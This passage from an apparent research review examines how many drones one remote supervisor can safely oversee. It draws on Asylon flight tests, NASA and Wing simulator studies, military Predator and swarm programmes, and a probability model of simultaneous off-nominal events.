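The comparison may understate the operators' workload, because the median of 23 covers the whole crew, including the pilots at the sites and the backup supervisors, who were sometimes bored. Of the two operators, the one with about 600 hours of drone flying reported a higher average workload than the one with 35. Ljungren suggested that the second operator's military drone experience and roughly 10,000 hours of video gaming had helped, but the first had also practiced less as an operator in the simulator. Two people are too few to separate these explanations.

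One score of 87 was far above the rest. The operator was overseeing six drones when intruder alerts came from three sites at once. One alert was planned, and another came from a drone whose alert threshold was set too cautiously. The operator took 24.7 seconds to start avoidance for the third drone, compared with 9 seconds in the model. The drones stayed well clear of other aircraft, but Ljungren concluded that the third event "exceeded the operator workload capacity".

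This delay is unsurprising given Anzen's own task times. If three alerts arrive together and the operator handles each one by hand in 9 seconds, the third drone starts its descent after 27 seconds. Once all three are descending, checking them takes 60% of the operator's time, which leaves 12 seconds in every 30 for the other three drones.

Ljungren argued that the original limit still held, because two of the test sites were at an active airport and Anzen's rules require sites to be at least five miles from one. That is reasonable for air traffic, since aircraft are unlikely to approach three distant, quiet sites at the same moment, but it doesn't address the badly set threshold. A company that copies one wrong setting to its whole fleet could get several false alerts at once, even far from an airport, and the operator would have to spend time on each before knowing it was false.

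### Help from other people

The 1:6 ratio leaves out most of the people who took part. Besides the operator and the backup supervisor, up to six safety pilots at the sites inspected the drones and watched the sky, so as many as eight people worked on six drones. The safety pilots spotted two crewed aircraft that the drones' receivers couldn't have detected because the aircraft weren't broadcasting their positions. They also told the operator about low cloud and poor visibility, which the weather display didn't show.

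In one security test, the operator reduced their load by handing the drone that needed close attention to the backup supervisor and keeping the other five. In another test, the operator had to leave without warning, and the backup supervisor took about 30 seconds to understand the situation and contact the safety pilots.

This help also had drawbacks. Communication was the most common problem crew members raised in interviews, and some of the safety pilots' warnings concerned aircraft that posed no threat. An operator without safety pilots would have fewer conversations to follow. Ljungren expected that drones with automated bases and better sensors for detecting other aircraft might not need people on site, but the flight tests didn't try that arrangement. The tests support a ratio of 1:6 for an operator with people on site, and are weaker evidence about an operator with only the backup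 supervisor.

The tests weren't fully independent either. Asylon supplied the drones, the simulator and most of the operators, and it had a commercial interest in the result. When it announced the flight tests, Asylon said that having one operator monitor several machines would make possible the return on investment the industry had long sought. Purdue University did much of the human factors analysis, which provides some outside scrutiny.

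### Applying the method elsewhere

The limit of six is specific to Asylon's mission, displays and level of automation. *Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)* (Ljungren and McLaughlin, 2024) lists what a company would need to exceed it, including drones that can detect aircraft without relying on position broadcasts, avoid unmapped obstacles and recognise people on the ground. Each of these capabilities would take a task away from the operator or let the operator check less often. The list also includes more redundancy, so that one failure would be less likely to affect several drones.

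The displays also matter. Scheff, Sadler and colleagues (2025), in *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS*, noted that the project used a separate ground station for each drone, and that a single interface for the whole fleet would change the mental demands. They gave Wing's ratio at the time as 1:16. Wing's supervisors don't watch live video, but Asylon's operators had to look at footage from every site.

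A more recent demonstration in Japan also suggests that watching video is a large part of the supervisor's workload. According to Washinmura's *KDDI and KDDI Smart Drone Successfully Demonstrate Simultaneous Operation of 10 Drones* (2026), pilots who constantly watched camera footage had been limited to about five drones. With a monitoring system that didn't depend on constant watching, one pilot in Tokyo oversaw ten drones in four parts of the country. Under a scan schedule, one would expect such an increase, because shorter or less frequent checks leave time for more aircraft. But a company's demonstration doesn't establish that one pilot can safely oversee ten drones.

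Other companies would therefore have to repeat the analysis for their own operations. Ljungren proposed a procedure for this and offered it as a basis for industry standards. A company would first time its operators with one drone, then test them with the calculated maximum number, both in normal flight and with problems such as an internet failure or several events at once. At least five operators would take part in the simulator, or all of them if the company has fewer, and they should be typical of its staff rather than the best. The company would begin flight tests only after confirming the timeline and finding the workload acceptable, for example if workload scores were lower than those published for air traffic control.

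This procedure never tests operators above the calculated maximum, and Anzen's tests stopped at six. Those tests support the claim that a trained operator with backup can oversee six of these drones, but they can't show that six is the most such an operator can manage. Crandall and Cummings could estimate a limit for their simulated robots because they included trials with more robots than people could manage well. If Anzen had given its operators seven or eight simulated drones, it could have seen whether scans started to run late where the timeline predicted, without risking real aircraft.

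## What NASA's studies found about workload and attention

Few NASA experiments have compared how the same people perform with different numbers of aircraft. In the clearest such comparison, pilots avoided other traffic about as well with five aircraft as with one, but fell well behind on tasks that had no alarm to remind them. In a later study, Oregon State University and Wing found no rise in workload even at 76 drones. The two results are compatible because each extra aircraft gave the pilots in the first study more tasks, while the extra drones in the second added very few.

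### One, three and five aircraft

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues (2019) tested fifteen active-duty drone pilots. Each pilot flew 40-minute scenarios with one, three and five simulated aircraft, in an order that varied between pilots. The aircraft behaved like the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, and flew in busy airspace in northern California.

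The pilots' main job was to stay clear of that traffic using a detect and avoid system. A yellow alert meant the pilot had to change course but had time to tell air traffic control first, and a red alert meant the pilot had to act at once. The traffic display covered only one selected aircraft at a time. If another aircraft was in danger, the pilot heard a sound, saw a warning on that aircraft's panel and had to select that aircraft before steering it away. The researchers scripted six conflicts in each scenario.

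The pilots also had to send aircraft to circle over points on the map for four or five minutes each, timing each visit with a stopwatch before moving the aircraft on. Twice in each scenario, they received a message to send the one aircraft with a camera on an urgent search.

| Measure | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to a traffic alert | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
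| Failures to stay well clear of traffic | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Extra time circling over a point | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Map points completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

The slower responses with three and five aircraft came mostly when two aircraft had conflicts at once. Pilots usually moved the selected aircraft first, after about 17 seconds, and the other after about 30. Some didn't notice the second conflict until it turned red and another alarm sounded. When only one aircraft was in danger, fleet size made no significant difference to response times. There were three failures in 265 conflicts, too few to show a trend. Only one, with five aircraft, came from a late response. In the other two, the pilot turned back towards the planned route too soon.

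The other work suffered much more. With one aircraft, pilots moved on about 16 seconds after the time was up, roughly as long as it takes to enter a command and talk to air traffic control. With five, they overstayed by more than three and a half minutes. No alarm sounded when a visit was complete or a traffic conflict had cleared, so pilots had to remember to check or happen to look. The lost time made the extra aircraft less productive. With three aircraft, pilots completed an average of 3.1 points per aircraft, but going from three to five added only about 1.7 points for each extra aircraft.

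This fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that most waiting came from problems nobody had noticed. It also suggests that some of the delay was avoidable. Monk and colleagues thought automatic return to course and preprogrammed visits would help. In interviews, pilots said they could comfortably manage at most about three aircraft alone, and they consistently described five as hard work, though the researchers didn't use a workload scale. The pilots' figure of three applies to aircraft that need a person to set up every move.

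### Delivery drones over San Diego

Delivery drones need much less of this attention. In 2020 NASA began working with Uber on a food delivery operation in which drones would fly preprogrammed routes. In *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, Smith, Sadler and colleagues showed ten experienced pilots slides of one person supervising nine such drones. The slides covered a normal flight, a battery failure, an airspace closure that affected four drones, and a closure and battery failure together.

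The pilots gave a median score of 6 out of 7 when asked whether the workload was low enough for them to respond properly. Their estimates of how many drones one person could manage ranged from 5 to 20, with an average of 13. But nobody operated anything, and Smith and colleagues pointed out that the pilots went through slides at a leisurely pace, without the time pressure of the real job.

In the simulation that followed, described in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022), pilots did have to respond. When airspace closed, they rerouted several drones at once, either by hand or with automated help. The help made their responses faster and significantly lowered their workload, though pilots almost always avoided the closed airspace either way. NASA's workload prediction model appears to be based on this experiment,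 which would mean each pilot had 12 drones. The researchers varied how many drones needed a new route, not how many each pilot supervised, so the results don't show whether 12 drones were harder to supervise than six.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared six drones with 12 in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures of Uncrewed Aerial*, but their participants only watched recordings. The ten participants all had a US commercial drone licence or at least ten hours of drone flying. They watched five stages of a delivery, from planning to return, and rated their workload after each. Average NASA-TLX workload was about a sixth higher with 12 drones. If the number of drones made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

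This result is better treated as inconclusive than as evidence that doubling the fleet has no effect. The analysis doesn't seem to account for each participant having rated both fleets, and that omission can hide a real difference. Zhang and colleagues also suggested that watching videos may have given participants a poor sense of the work, or that six drones were already too many. Trust had a clearer effect, with participants who had more trust in the automation preferring to let it handle the flight, delivery and return.

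### Where the "limit of four" comes from

The limit of four aircraft per supervisor often credited to NASA comes from work on MPATH, the ground control software at NASA's Langley Research Center. According to Aerospace America, researchers showed operators static mock-ups of the display with ten aircraft. The operators worried about the amount of information and expected their attention to suffer. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

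Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the conference talk, told Aerospace America that the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". She called this the first practical indication of what the ratio should be. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, was more cautious in the same article. He said the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation, and that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

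So the limit of four came from opinions about a display, and none of this work measured a failure at five aircraft. MPATH's two published usability studies had six and seven participants, who each flew one aircraft. Politowicz and colleagues also tried two aircraft at once, one real and one simulated, but a researcher was at the controls. The lessons were about the software, such as the need for a quicker way to switch between aircraft and a better view of the one not selected. Attention could lapse even with one aircraft. At least one participant in the usability studies didn't notice until after the flight that the control link had dropped.

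Langley's researchers don't treat four aircraft as a general limit. In *NASA Study*, Chancey and Politowicz (2024) answered "it depends" to the question of how many a person can handle. They listed earlier estimates that ranged from two aircraft to 12 missiles, along with Zipline's ratio of one operator to 24 aircraft.

The other numbers that participants offered in NASA-supported studies are also opinions:

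| Suggested limit | Who suggested it | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 | Pilots in Monk and colleagues' simulation | Flown one, three and five simulated aircraft |
| 4 | One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study | Watched recordings of 6 and 12 drones |
| 5 to 20, average 13 | Pilots in Smith and colleagues' walkthrough | Looked at slides of nine drones |

The lowest figure came from the only group that had controlled several aircraft, which is a reason to take it more seriously. But those aircraft needed the most help, so the figure can't serve as a limit for drones that fly whole deliveries by themselves.

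### Interruptions and crowded airspace

A supervisor who turns to one aircraft stops watching the others. Langley's DRACO study (Distracted Remote-operators in Autonomous Concepts of Operation) tests how that affects situation awareness. Drone operators and pilots watch ten-minute recordings of two or four air taxis. A memory task takes them away from the recording for short or long periods, either rarely or frequently. They must say whether a mark is in the same place as it was three steps earlier, which occupies the mind much as a radio call or a faulty aircraft would. At random moments the recording stops and the researchers ask where each aircraft is, how high it is flying and whether it is turning.

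Chancey and Politowicz expected awareness to fall as interruptions became longer or more frequent and as the number of aircraft grew, because memory of each aircraft fades while attention is elsewhere. They thought people with an accurate mental picture of how the operation works might lose less awareness. Earlier evidence was mixed. In a 2014 experiment they cited, students watched up to three videos, and interruptions made them worse at understanding the situation but not at perceiving its details.

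DRACO can't settle the question yet. By October 2024, the researchers had tested eight of a planned 30 people. They intended to start submitting papers in March 2025, but no results appear to be public. Any results will cover at most four aircraft.

*Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight Multi Operator*, by Petty and Ghatas, describes another Langley experiment, the Multi Operator Technology Assessment (MOTA), which tested crowded airspace. Ten participants, in groups of five, flew simulated drones in the same area. Each person flew only one drone at a time, so the experiment didn't test how many drones one person can oversee. In the easiest scenario, the routes didn't overlap. In the hardest, one drone made an emergency landing and another flew straight home while onboard software steered the drones clear of one another.

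Participants rated mental demand at 3.9 out of 10 in the easiest scenario and 3.8 in the hardest. This suggests that off-nominal events add little work when the automation handles the avoidance, but participants went through the scenarios in the same order every day, so practice may have offset the added difficulty. Members of the research team also filled in for absent participants and answered the questionnaires. Petty and Ghatas called the results exploratory. The low ratings also don't show how someone would cope with several drones, since each participant oversaw only one and had no other tasks. Even so, participants wanted to know more about where the emergency landing software was taking their drone.

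### The case against counting aircraft

Adams and colleagues argue that performance doesn't necessarily get worse as a supervisor takes on more aircraft. They say the idea that it must came from research on ground robots in the early 2010s and doesn't hold for highly autonomous drones. Someone directing robots through a maze has to help each one, so every robot adds work. Wing's drones rarely need such help, so their supervisor mainly watches the airspace and the weather. A helicopter crossing the area is one thing to watch whether there are 30 drones below it or 76, and the supervisor can pause them all with one command.

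They argued that even the work of watching the drones should grow slowly, because people scan a crowded display efficiently. For their computer model of the job they used this formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

workload = workload with one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))

Going from 30 drones to 76 raises workload by about 17% under this formula, compared with about 150% if every drone added the same amount. The researchers took the 0.5 from their earlier projects rather than from measurements of Wing's pilots.

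Seven Wing pilots took part in the simulator study, but the researchers excluded one because of incorrect settings. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had worked at Wing for between one month and four and a half years. Each did two one-hour sessions on the same day. The first session had about 30 drones, which flew from 10 launch sites for three of the pilots and from 24 for the other three. The second had an average of 76 drones and 24 launch sites for all six. In each session, the pilots dealt with one approaching crewed aircraft, then two that overlapped in time, then bad weather.

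| Average result | 10 sites, 27 drones | 24 sites, 31 drones | 24 sites, 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload estimated from sensors, out of 100 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots, out of 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Actions such as clicks and questions, per pilot | 181 | 344 | 206 |

Measured workload hardly changed with the number of drones, growing even less than the formula predicted. A single crewed aircraft raised it slightly, by about the same amount with 30 drones as with 76. With more drones in the air, pilots spent a larger share of their glances on crewed traffic and a smaller share on their own drones. These results fit the argument that most of the supervisor's work comes from outside the fleet. The number of drones seemed to matter only when two crewed aircraft approached. Workload was then slightly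 higher with more drones, mostly in the later minutes, but still far from overload.

The spread of the operation may have mattered more. Pilots with 24 launch sites took nearly twice as many actions as those with ten, although they had about the same number of drones. But a different group of three pilots worked in each condition, and individual pilots varied widely, so the difference could reflect their habits.

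Adams and colleagues concluded that their results "debunk the traditional theory". That is too strong for a study of six people who all worked with the larger fleet second, because practice in the first session could have hidden an increase in workload. The researchers themselves attributed the better awareness scores in the second session to learning.

Those scores are also less reassuring than they look. None of the questions asked about a particular drone, and for most of them the right answer was "no" or the name of any aircraft on the traffic display. The weather task was harder. In the first session, four of the six pilots still hadn't paused operations more than two minutes after the weather report changed, and three still hadn't after more than five minutes. A score of 93% therefore didn't reflect most pilots' slow response to the one event that required action. Fleet size doesn't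 seem to have caused the delays, since only one pilot appears to have been late in the second session, which had more than twice as many drones.

The study also left out much of what makes the job difficult when something goes wrong. No pilot had to deal with a drone in trouble, order one to land immediately or talk to staff at the launch sites. Wing supplied the pilots, the software and the site, and it benefits commercially if regulators accept high ratios of drones to pilots. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the researchers made, which is that in normal flight a trained pilot can watch 76 highly automated drones with little more measurable effort than 30. The researchers planned a second phase to test factors they expected to make the job harder, such as the size and variety of the area.

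Comparing this study with the others shows that the number of aircraft per supervisor matters more when each aircraft adds more work. In Monk and colleagues' simulation, every aircraft had its own stopwatch, route changes and calls to air traffic control. The air taxis in Saephan and Sadler's data each needed radio calls too. In the Wing simulator, however, the pilots' main tasks were the same for the whole fleet.

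### From a ratio to a list of conditions

NASA's m:N working group, which prepares white papers for the FAA and standards bodies, came to a similar view. Jay Shively, who had worked on multi-aircraft control at NASA, led the group until he retired, and Andy Lacher of NASA and Andy Thurling of the drone company DroneUp then took over. By July 2025 the group had finished papers on airspace integration and small drones and needed new topics. Aptima recorded five subgroups that would continue the work, none of which was assigned to find a universal ratio. They covered human intervention in exceptional cases, small drones, crew design, system design, and how to verify that an operation works.

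Julie Adams presented the Wing results at that meeting. She also compared three uses of multiple aircraft and concluded that the need to communicate had changed workload and performance more than the number of aircraft had. This was one speaker's conclusion, though DroneLife later described it as a finding of research from the meeting. The Wing simulation alone can't support it, because pilots there had almost no communicating to do. It is consistent with the air taxi results, in which radio calls took up more and more of the pilot's time.

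Samantha Emerson, the Aptima scientist who leads the contract supporting the group, told DroneLife that the limits depend on traffic, area and the human's role. The studies show how each of these can change the job:

- **Traffic:** each crewed aircraft that comes close needs the supervisor's attention, however many drones are flying, as in the Wing simulator.
- **Area:** a larger area can contain several separate problems. When two crewed aircraft approached far apart in the Wing simulator, pilots couldn't gather information about both at once, as they could when the two were close together.
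- **Role:** pilots who had to direct every move in Monk and colleagues' simulation found three aircraft about enough, while Wing's pilots mostly watched and decided whether to pause.

The group, which now calls itself the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations group, continued its work with new subgroups at a March 2026 meeting at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. According to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)*, one subgroup is working out what it would take to manage such operations in airspace shared with all other traffic.

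The list of conditions is more accurate than a single ratio but harder for a regulator to use. A regulator can't tell from it how much a busier airspace should lower the permitted number of aircraft, or whether better automation can make up for a larger area. To find out, researchers would have to vary traffic, automation and area separately while keeping the number of aircraft the same, and none of the studies so far has done this for all three.

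The newest simulation doesn't fill that gap either. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes an exercise in which supervisors from Wisk, a company developing self-flying air taxis, each oversaw three simulated aircraft in the San Francisco Bay Area. They spoke directly to air traffic controllers in routine flight and when something went wrong. The researchers measured response times, delays, situation awareness and workload, but AVweb reported no results and mentioned no other ratio for comparison. Since each aircraft added air traffic control work, the results should be more relevant to air taxis than those of the Wing study.

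## What military programmes learned about controlling several aircraft

The US Air Force tried to have one pilot control several aircraft long before delivery companies did. In 2005 it began testing a ground station from which one pilot could fly four Predators, armed drones used mostly for surveillance. Pilots began using the station for flights over Iraq the next year, but it never replaced the normal one crew per aircraft. The difficult part was deciding who would look after the other three Predators when one needed the pilot's full attention.

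### One pilot and four Predators

A Predator flight normally had a crew of three. The pilot flew the aircraft and commanded the mission, a sensor operator controlled the cameras, and an intelligence coordinator dealt with the people who needed the information. Under what the Air Force called multi-aircraft control, several aircraft shared one pilot. McGrogan and Schneider (2011) explained in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* that each aircraft would keep its own sensor operator and coordinator. Four aircraft would therefore need one pilot instead of four, but the total crew would shrink by only a quarter, from twelve people to nine.

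The first tests took place over southern Nevada in September 2005. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, one pilot controlled two aircraft on the first two days and four on the next two. The following March, a squadron flew its first mission over Iraq with the system. Under the plan described in Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, from July 2006, the pilot would attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near static targets and their sensor operators kept collecting images. Pilots trained on real missions, starting with one or two aircraft. They had moved up to three by summer 2006 and expected to reach four by January 2007.

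This plan worked only if nothing urgent happened with the other three aircraft during the attack. If one of them developed a fault, or people left a building it was watching, the pilot would have two urgent jobs at once.

The system didn't spread. In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said that each Predator still had one crew and one ground station, which he called "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews (2009). That July, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* reported that multi-aircraft control was still being tested. Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* noted that the Air Force had one station that could control up to four Predators but it was "seldom used operationally". An executive at General Atomics, which makes the Predator, told Host (*AFA 2019*, 2019) that the company's earlier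 multi-aircraft system "was not adopted".

The U.S. Air Force was short of drone pilots and wanted each to control several aircraft. Its *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (May 2009) put the shortage for larger drones at about 100 pilots and called for an improved multi-aircraft control system by September 2010. In a briefing two months later, the Air Force (2009) estimated that 50 continuous patrols needed 570 pilots, and projected that 150 would be enough if pilots controlled several aircraft and automation handled half the patrols. In practice, the Air Force added pilots. *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), by the U.S. government's audit office, GAO, found that the number of active-duty drone pilots had more than tripled since 2008, while their workload had also risen.

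### When one aircraft needs a pilot to itself

The system most likely failed because it reduced the number of pilots needed only during quiet periods. McGrogan and Schneider's work supports this inference. They built a computer model of a Predator pilot's shift and checked it with pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard. The model scores how heavily each task loads different mental channels, such as vision and hearing, and adds a penalty when simultaneous tasks compete for the same channel. Listening to two radio conversations therefore scores higher than listening to one while watching a map. Based on the pilots' feedback, the researchers treated a score of 60 as saturation, above which performance might suffer over long periods.

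With one or two aircraft on quiet surveillance, the predicted workload score stayed below 25 for 91% of the time and never reached saturation. With four, it was above 60 for 21% of the time, or about 38 minutes of a three-hour shift, even with nothing unusual happening. When the researchers added fast-changing events, the score regularly passed 100. Much of the load came from overlapping tasks and communication, as it did for the air taxi pilots in Saephan and Sadler's queueing study.

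These scores may be too high, because the model doesn't let pilots cope by postponing or dropping tasks. On the other hand, it assumes that the sensor operators and equipment work perfectly except in an emergency.

The Air Force also had a prototype station with a second pilot's desk, so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency or a fast-changing situation. That solves the attention problem but uses up some of the pilots saved. McGrogan and Schneider estimated the savings with a separate simulation, in which aircraft on demanding missions each had their own pilot:

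| Aircraft per pilot | Pilots saved if the ratio always held | Pilots saved in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 67% |

Most of the saving comes from giving each pilot a second aircraft. Going from three to four saves only another 7 percentage points, and the workload model predicted that a pilot with four would be saturated for a fifth of the time in quiet flight. The savings in the table hold only if workload never limits what a pilot can do. On these figures, two aircraft per pilot looks like a better choice than four.

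General Atomics took a different approach in August 2019, when it demonstrated a system that lets one pilot control several Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, in transit and on routine surveillance. If one of them gets a strike mission or a fast-changing surveillance task, the pilot hands it to a separate ground station with its own crew, according to a company statement republished by UAS Vision. Under the 2006 plan, the pilot would have kept the other three aircraft during the attack, whereas now the pilot gives up the aircraft that needs attention and keeps those on routine tasks. The handover carries its own risks, as the 2006 crash of a Predator near Nogales, Arizona, had shown.

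In a later technology demonstration, Air Force special operations crews controlled three Reapers from one workstation. *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC*, General Atomics' account of its own product, quotes a colonel who called this important for reducing the number of people needed.

### Experiments with one, two and four aircraft

Laboratory research had already suggested that even two aircraft could be hard for one person to manage. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated military missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system failures. Some had no automated help, some had audible alerts for failures, and some had an autopilot.

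Both aids improved performance, but the autopilot helped with more of the job because it freed attention for tasks it didn't perform itself, including the target search. Dixon and colleagues proposed that one person could fully control two drones if the automation was reliable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed the work in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* and took it as a warning that people may have limited capacity to control several vehicles that each need help with both navigation and cameras, especially if the automation makes mistakes.

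Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested how much the automation should do. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a target-finding task. They worked manually, approved the computer's proposals, or had a limited time to veto them. The computer's advice was always right for one group and right 95% of the time for the other. The participants did not know in advance which they would get.

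People performed clearly better when they approved the automation's decisions than when they controlled the aircraft manually or could only veto those decisions. More automation therefore didn't always help, even with four aircraft. But the sample was small, with twelve people, and less reliable automation lowered trust as the number of aircraft grew. Cummings and colleagues also pointed out that approval creates a task for every decision. It may therefore work with four aircraft but overwhelm someone supervising twenty.

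Supervisors can also start approving a computer's plans without checking them properly. In a 2006 study that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, people supervised four, six or eight simulated combat aircraft and could accept, reject or replace the computer's plans. They got used to accepting plans that were usually right, and they attacked more non-targets at higher levels of automation. The designers settled on four aircraft.

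Human vetoes over automated weapons have failed in war. US Patriot missile crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to stop the system from firing at what it had identified as a threat. They didn't stop it from shooting down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three people died. The short deadline, confusing displays and poor training all contributed.

The military estimates that Cummings and colleagues collected vary with what the person has to do:

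| Vehicles | The person's job | Suggested number |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Navigate and search for targets, with reliable automation | 2 |
| Combat aircraft | Accept, reject or replace plans | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Replan when something unexpected happens | 5 |
| Search munitions | Set overall goals while the weapons coordinate | 8 |
| Cruise missiles | Manage the mission while the missiles fly themselves | 12 |

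Cummings and colleagues explained the pattern with three layers of control. The innermost keeps a vehicle in stable flight, the next follows a route and avoids forbidden areas, and the outermost manages the mission. A person can supervise more vehicles when automation handles the two inner layers. If either of those fails, the mission layer fails too, and the person has to deal with the failed inner layer first, which leaves little attention for the other vehicles.

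The two highest numbers are for weapons. A cruise missile is meant to be destroyed, so nobody has to land it, and these numbers are a poor guide to how many aircraft one person can bring back safely.

### Giving orders to groups

All these studies count vehicles, but a person can also give one order to a whole group. The Air Force's 2009 plan described a single operator monitoring a swarm of partly autonomous drones. The drones would avoid one another and determine which of them was best placed for each request. Software would do much of the work that had occupied the Predator pilot.

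DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) that aimed to go from several people per aircraft to one person commanding six or more. In tests over the Arizona desert, real drones flew with simulated ones while the testers interfered with their communications and satellite navigation. The aircraft shared information and divided up the work with little human contact. The programme mainly tested whether the aircraft could cooperate, so it provides little evidence about how many one person could supervise when cooperation broke down.

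Another DARPA programme, OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), put more strain on the person. It aimed to let small infantry units use as many as 250 small air and ground robots in cities. Julie Adams, who later led the Wing simulator study, worked with one of the teams. She and two colleagues reported the results in 2023, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

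In the field trials, one trained commander directed about 100 robots by choosing from prepared "plays", such as surrounding a building. The commander could adjust a play, but the software assigned the robots and planned their routes. Wearable sensors estimated the commander's workload, much as they later did for Wing's pilots. The estimate repeatedly rose above the overload threshold, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions.

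This result shows that a trained person can get useful work out of 100 robots, which would be impossible if each one needed its own instructions. But the commander's workload still came in bursts, even though the commander never steered the robots individually. A swarm can also complete its mission after some of its robots have broken down or crashed, so mission completion is a lenient test.

If a commander divides 100 robots into five groups and gives each group one play, there are five plays to follow, so a ratio of 1:5 describes the routine work better than 1:100. But faults still happen to individual robots. If each robot developed a fault every ten hours, an invented figure, 100 robots would produce ten faults an hour, or one every six minutes, however they were grouped. The number of groups matters most if the commander can ignore those faults, but the number of robots still matters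 if somebody has to deal with each one.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The newest military programmes give the job of supervising to a pilot who is already flying. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to accompany crewed fighters, whose pilots would direct them. The usual ratio is two per fighter. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, used it in 2023 to plan for 1,000 of the jets alongside 500 fighters, and had earlier spoken of as many as five per fighter. These planning figures weren't based on a measured limit on what a pilot can do.

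The first two designs began flying in August and October 2025. Also that October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older jet drone, over Nevada. The flight showed that the link and controls worked, but it involved only one drone, so it did not show how many the pilot could have managed.

Much larger numbers usually describe how many aircraft software can coordinate. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, reported that their company's system coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. In this system, learned models propose actions, fixed rules check them, and a human can override them. This doesn't mean that one person could follow 200 aircraft well enough to know when to override.

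### What applies to civil fleets

The military numbers don't apply well to delivery drones. Limits of two to five aircraft are probably too low for routine deliveries, because the supervisor doesn't search for targets or fire weapons and the aircraft follow simpler routes. But a Predator pilot with four aircraft also had a sensor operator watching through each one's camera. A supervisor with 20 delivery drones has no such help, and may have much less flying experience than an Air Force pilot.

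The staffing problem does carry over, and it can be worse at high ratios. Suppose that at any moment 5% of a fleet of 100 aircraft need one person each, which takes five people. At 1:4, the other 95 aircraft need about 24 more people, for a total of 29 instead of the 25 that the ratio implies. At 1:20, the rest need only about five more, so the total is ten instead of five, and the real ratio is 1:10. A well-automated delivery fleet should have far fewer aircraft needing individual attention, and at 0.1% the effect on average staffing nearly disappears. A company that wants a high ratio therefore has to know both how often its aircraft need individual attention and how many a supervisor can watch when they don't.

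Group commands such as Wing's pause are useful in civil flight too, but they work best when the same response is safe for every aircraft. An order for 50 drones to land immediately could put one on an empty lawn and another on a busy road.

The biggest difference between military and civil operations is who bears the risk. A military commander can decide that a mission is worth losing some aircraft, and in OFFSET a few minutes of overload was acceptable because the mission still succeeded. People living under a delivery route haven't agreed to that trade-off. It matters little to them that 99 drones completed their deliveries if the hundredth fell on someone while the supervisor was overloaded, so a civil test has to record what happens to each aircraft during periods of overload.

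## When several aircraft need help at once

A remote supervisor can be idle for most of a shift and still face two problems at the same moment. Suppose each drone has an off-nominal event once every 10 flight hours, and each event takes 5 minutes to handle. With 20 drones, the supervisor gets two events an hour and is busy about 17% of the time, well under the 70% limit that many researchers use. But there is a 15% chance that another event will start before the supervisor finishes handling the first. With 100 drones, the chance is 56%.

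The formula is:

chance of overlap = 1 − exp(−(N − 1)λs)

Here N is the number of aircraft, λ is the number of events per aircraft per hour, s is the handling time in hours and exp is the exponential function. With 20 drones, the other 19 produce an average of 19 × 0.1 × 1/12, or 0.158, events in five minutes. The chance that they produce none is exp(−0.158), or 85%, so the chance of at least one is 15%.

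| Drones | Share of time busy | Chance of overlap | Overlaps per 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 3% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 8% | 7% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 17% | 15% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 42% | 34% | 13 |
| 100 | 83% | 56% | 45 |

Going from 10 drones to 20 doubles the number of events but quadruples the number of overlaps, because each event is also about twice as likely to coincide with another.

An overlap does no harm if the second drone can wait. Suppose one event in a hundred can't wait. About once in 40 shifts, a supervisor with 20 drones will be busy when such an event starts. With 100 drones, this will happen roughly every other shift. A regulator could set the maximum number of drones per supervisor by deciding how often this may happen, and that limit might be far below the number that average workload allows.

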